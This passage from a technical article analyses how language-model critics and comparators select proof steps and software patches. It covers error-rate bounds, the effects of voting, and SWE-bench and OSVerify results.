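The success rate is also the area under a ROC curve, the graph of t against f as a verifier becomes more lenient. A verifier with a fixed verdict for each step gives only one point, (f, t). The area under the straight lines joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (1 + t − f)/2. In general, the area under a ROC curve is the chance that a random sound step scores higher than a random unsound one, with ties counted as half.

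### Certifiers as comparators

A certifier never accepts an unsound step, so f = 0 and its comparator has edge t/2. If the certifier accepts half of the sound steps, the comparator succeeds 75% of the time, the same rate as with a one-sided verifier that catches half of the unsound steps. In both cases, all the errors come from the coin flips that break ties.

However, a certifier can work very badly as a filter. Suppose a pool contains three sound steps and the certifier accepts each independently with probability 10%. Discarding every rejected step then loses all three sound steps 73% of the time. Requiring a step to pass several runs makes this loss more likely.

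A prover should therefore act only on a certifier's acceptances. It can take any step the certifier accepts. If the certifier accepts none, the prover can keep the whole pool and choose another way. If the certifier is randomized, one acceptance in several runs is enough. Twenty independent runs would raise the 10% chance of acceptance to 88%.

In the VERITAS experiments, the automatic prover proved one of 37 provable theorems, so it behaves roughly like a certifier with t = 3%. A comparator built from it would beat chance by little more than one percentage point, but a filter built from it would have rejected the other 36 theorems.

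### Why more critic runs eventually hurt

Sunkaraneni and colleagues extend their bound on the committee's failures to critics that make both errors. Each critic run rejects a sound step with probability at most γ and an unsound one with probability at least β, and a single rejection still discards a step. With k proposals, m critic runs per step and r comparator votes per pair, Proposition 3 bounds the chance of failing to take a sound step by

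P(no sound step in the pool) + mγ + k²(1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²).

The new term, mγ, comes from considering one sound step in the pool, chosen by a fixed rule such as taking the lowest-numbered. Each of the m runs rejects this step with probability at most γ, so by the union bound, the chance that any run rejects it is at most mγ, even if the runs are not independent. If no run rejects it, the earlier argument about the step with the most pairwise wins applies unchanged.

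This example uses γ = 0.06, β = 0.69, σ = 0.40, k = 8 and r = 15. The table leaves out the chance that the pool contains no sound step.

| Critic runs m | Losing the sound step, mγ | Choosing an unsound one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Two runs are best here. With a one-sided critic, the total would keep falling as m grew.

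The best number of critic runs also depends on the number of comparator votes, r. When r is 21 or more, the bound is lowest without a critic. At r = 31, it is 0.003 without a critic and 0.06 with one critic run. This reverses the result for one-sided verifiers, where the comparator was nearly redundant. The reversal depends on independent votes and an edge of 0.40 on every pair, which are demanding conditions for a real judge.

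When the pool contains several sound steps, Proposition 3 overstates the chance of discarding all of them, because it accounts for only one. If the pool has three sound steps and the critic's errors on them are independent, two runs discard all three with probability 0.0016, compared with 0.12 in the table.

### Counting verdicts

The rule "one rejection discards the step" suits a verifier whose rejections are proofs. When both errors occur, it is better to run the verifier m times and keep the step if the share of acceptances exceeds a cutoff halfway between f and t. By Hoeffding's inequality, each kind of error then has probability at most

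e^(−m(t − f)²/2).

Suppose a verifier accepts a sound step with probability t = 0.94 and an unsound step with probability f = 0.31. Running it 25 times independently, and keeping a step only if enough runs accept it, brings the rates of rejecting sound steps and accepting unsound ones both below 1%. Discarding a step after any rejection in 25 runs would lose 79% of the sound steps.

Persistent errors weaken this method too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact condition under which a majority vote makes the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge accepts each correct one 90% of the time. Half of the wrong answers are persuasive and pass 70% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. After one verdict, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. With very many votes, the majority accepts every correct answer and every persuasive wrong one,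 so the share falls to 67%.

The majority vote hurts whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances, as it does here (1.25 against 1.11). Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

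### Measured error rates of language-model judges

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often language-model critics accepted correct and incorrect answers. We can use these rates to calculate the edge of a comparator built from a critic's verdicts, then compare it with the edge they measured when a model read both answers together.

| Task | Correct answers accepted (t) | Incorrect answers accepted (f) | Edge from verdicts, (t − f)/2 | Edge of direct comparison |
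|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder levels | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GSM-Plus | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judged by Qwen3.6-27B | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Direct comparison was better on both MATH and GSM-Plus. On SWE-bench Verified, the critic accepted nearly every patch, and it accepted incorrect patches slightly more often than correct ones, so its verdicts would have been no better than chance.

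The earlier calculation used the average rates for MATH, γ = 0.06, β = 0.69 and σ = 0.40. Because these are not worst-case bounds, the calculation only illustrates the formula.

Averages over many problems can also exaggerate how well a judge separates two answers to the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts every answer to easy problems, where 90% are correct, and rejects every answer to hard ones, where 10% are correct. With equal numbers of easy and hard answers, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, which would imply an edge of 0.4. But the judge gives any two answers to the same problem the same verdict, so its real edge is zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a mild version of this effect for scores on software patches, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within single tasks.

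False rejections can be just as uneven across tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. For each model, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad. On those tasks t = f = 0, and rerunning the program would not help. The remaining tasks had few false rejections, so an average γ describes neither group of tasks.

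### Selecting patches on SWE-bench Verified

The main experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested critics and comparators together on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-benchVerified. GPT-5.4 nano produced eight patches for each task, each in a separate run. Every selection method chose from the same stored patches, without access to the hidden test results.

A critic read the task description and one patch, then predicted whether the patch would fix the problem without breaking anything. A comparator read two patches. Before choosing one or declaring a tie, it had to state the probable cause of the failure, list each patch's changes and judge whether they addressed that cause. It was told not to favor a patch for being longer or more thorough.

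The full procedure made five critic calls per patch and five comparator calls per pair. It discarded patches with too few favourable critic votes and ran a tournament among the rest. If it had discarded every patch, it chose the one with the most favourable critic votes.

As reported earlier, the full procedure raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 76.4%. Perfect selection would have reached 79.0%, so the procedure achieved 78% of the possible gain. However, the 67.0% baseline came from a separate run. A random patch from the pool passed 68.4% of the time, and relative to that baseline the procedure achieved about 75% of the possible gain.

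Of the 118 failed tasks, 105 had no correct patch in the pool, so better selection could have solved only the other 13. Doubling the pool to 16 patches would have helped little, since it raised the share of tasks with a correct patch from 79.0% to 79.2%.

Stricter critic gates lost some of the benefit:

| Favourable votes required, out of five | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 75.8% |
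| 1 or 2 | 76.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 76.2% |
| 5 | 76.0% |

The pattern fits Proposition 3, because a gate that requires all five votes discards a patch after a single rejection. But the best and worst results differ by only three tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. False rejections were also unusually harmless in this pool, because where at least one patch was correct, about seven of the eight were correct on average. A hard proof state with only one sound step in the pool would be a much tougher test.

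Without a gate, the tournament rules also gave similar results. Counting pairwise wins solved 75.8% of tasks, as did a rule based on strict dominance. Comparing the current winner with each of the other patches in turn solved 75.6%, and a knockout bracket solved 74.6%.

Extra votes soon stopped helping. With comparators alone, one call per pair solved 75.5% of tasks at a total cost of $0.97 per task, three calls solved 76.2% for $1.10, and fifteen solved 75.9% for $1.85. If the comparator were more likely than not to prefer each correct patch to each incorrect one, and its votes were independent, fifteen calls should have been clearly better than three. They probably weren't because the comparator repeats its mistakes from one call to the next.

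Comparators alone gave mixed results on patches from three other models. Compared with choosing a patch at random, they raised success from 66.4% to 72.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 53.8% to 67.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and from 56.0% to 61.0% for Gemma-4-31B. Choosing the shortest patch did better still for Gemma, at 62.8%, but its 29.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was far worse than random choice.

### When comparison lowers success

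A comparator can also have a negative edge, and then majority voting strengthens the wrong preference. This seems to have happened on CommonGen, where a model must write text that includes a given set of concepts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues counted an output as successful only if it included every concept. The first proposal succeeded on 80.5% of 992 tasks, and the committee's choice succeeded on 73.0%.

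The comparators lowered performance. Critics alone reached 80.7%, while comparators alone reached 72.7%. The researchers attribute the loss to a mismatch between how the comparators ranked outputs and what the task required. For example, a comparator may select the more natural sentence even when that sentence omits a required concept. The committee also used 28 times as many tokens as the first proposal.

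Gains on other everyday language tasks were small. The committee improved success by 2.1 percentage points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and by 1.0 and 0.1 points on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Developers should therefore measure the comparator's edge on labeled pairs from their own task before relying on its choices.

### Capping false rejections

If some false rejections are unavoidable, one can set a limit on them and catch as many bad candidates as possible within it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) introduces *OSVerify*, a method that takes this approach. It assumes that AI systems produce more candidate solutions than experts can read, that few of these candidates are valid, and that experts will check whatever the verifier lets through. The paper uses "one-sided" more loosely than Assumption 3 does, since it allows a small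 positive γ.

The method first searches for specific errors and then votes on whether each is real and serious. It searches the whole solution and smaller pieces of it, splitting the text up to twice. A solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one proposed error receives. The method rejects a solution when its score reaches a threshold set by the cap on false rejections.

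The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected under each cap. Every method with voting used 16 votes. The last row for each dataset used a copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to judge proposed errors.

| Dataset and method | 0% cap | 5% cap | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Putnam100**: votes on whole solutions | 0 | 38 | 46 |
| OSVerify | 0 | 70 | 78 |
| OSVerify, trained | 86 | 90 | 92 |
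| **Hard2Verify**: votes on whole solutions | 61 | 69 | 76 |
| OSVerify | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| OSVerify, trained | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| **FirstProof-Eval** (research problems): votes on whole solutions | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| OSVerify | 50 | 58 | 61 |
| OSVerify, trained | 58 | 62 | 63 |

The 0% column is the closest to a one-sided critic, but it doesn't establish that γ = 0, because Putnam100 has only 50 valid solutions. Even if a verifier accepts all of them, its false-rejection rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they report results, which makes every method look better. When they used separate solutions to set thresholds for a 10% cap, OSVerify without training rejected 3 of the 50 valid solutions and 47 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting on whole solutions rejected 1 valid solution and 17 invalid ones.

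Rejecting a solution if any of 16 votes is unfavourable is the best rule for a one-sided critic, but with this model it exceeded even the 10% cap on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. Rejecting only when all 16 votes were unfavourable stayed within the 5% cap but caught just 20% and 30% of the invalid solutions, respectively. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, however, rejecting after one unfavourable vote caught 83% of the invalid solutions without rejecting a valid one. The best rule therefore depends on how often the judge raises false alarms.

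Measuring false rejections also requires correct labels. The researchers re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions labeled valid were invalid. One depended on a false claim about how a rectangle can be cut into smaller ones. Before the correction, a perfect verifier would have appeared to reject 12% of valid solutions.

Reducing false acceptances saves experts a lot of reading. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is valid. With the 5% cap and the rates for research problems, experts would read 100 candidates for each valid one without a filter, about 68 after voting on whole solutions, and about 45 after OSVerify.

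### Which error costs more

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* prioritizes avoiding false rejections because rejecting a rare valid solution could mean losing a discovery. Balcan and colleagues consider false acceptances worse because a rejected step can be retried. The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what happens after the verdict.

Balcan and colleagues analyse a system in which a model proposes next steps until a learned verifier accepts one. If the model reaches a limit on attempts, the system outputs "I don't know". The system never gives a wrong answer if the verifier never accepts a bad step. Their bound on the chance of a wrong final answer depends on the verifier's false acceptances, while false rejections add only to the bound on the chance of "I don't know".

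*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives formulas showing that false rejections can do little harm in such a system. Suppose 20% of proposals are sound, and a step must pass five independent checks, each of which accepts 94% of sound steps and 31% of unsound ones. The model then needs an average of 6.7 proposals for each accepted step, compared with 4.9 without false rejections, and 1.5% of accepted steps are unsound. False rejections do more harm when attempts are limited. With at most eight proposals, the verifier accepts none of them 27% of the time, compared with 16% without false rejections.

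Protecting sound proposals from rejection makes more sense when they are rare and an expert or a proof assistant will check the final result anyway. If only one proposal in a thousand is sound, replacing a wrongly rejected one takes another thousand proposals on average, and if the model found it by luck, it may never find another. Because the final result will be checked, a false acceptance wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

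In a single proof, a step-by-step prover in Lean can face easy states, where a strict critic saves more time than it loses, and hard states, where the prover should be slow to discard anything. The case for strictness is much stronger for a long informal argument that nobody will check afterwards.

A verifier that must never make one kind of error may have to make many of the other kind. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which exactly one possible chain of reasoning is wrong and the verifier has to learn which. With 1,000 possible chains, a verifier that must never accept the wrong one may have to reject all 999 correct chains before it knows which is wrong. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every chain until it has accepted the wrong one, and it makes no other mistakes.

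The two errors can also be linked. In another of their constructions, the model behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a step, and then often proposes a particular bad step that it would otherwise almost never produce. A verifier trained only on examples from a perfect verifier never encounters that situation, so its early false rejections lead to later false acceptances. Training the verifier on its own interactions with the model avoids this problem.

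A system can also pass doubtful cases to a better checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) treats the frequency of these handoffs as a third quantity to keep low, along with the two error rates, and notes that making both errors rare may require more handoffs. A prover could act on the critic's verdict when repeated runs clearly favour one side, and send the remaining steps to a longer search or an expert.
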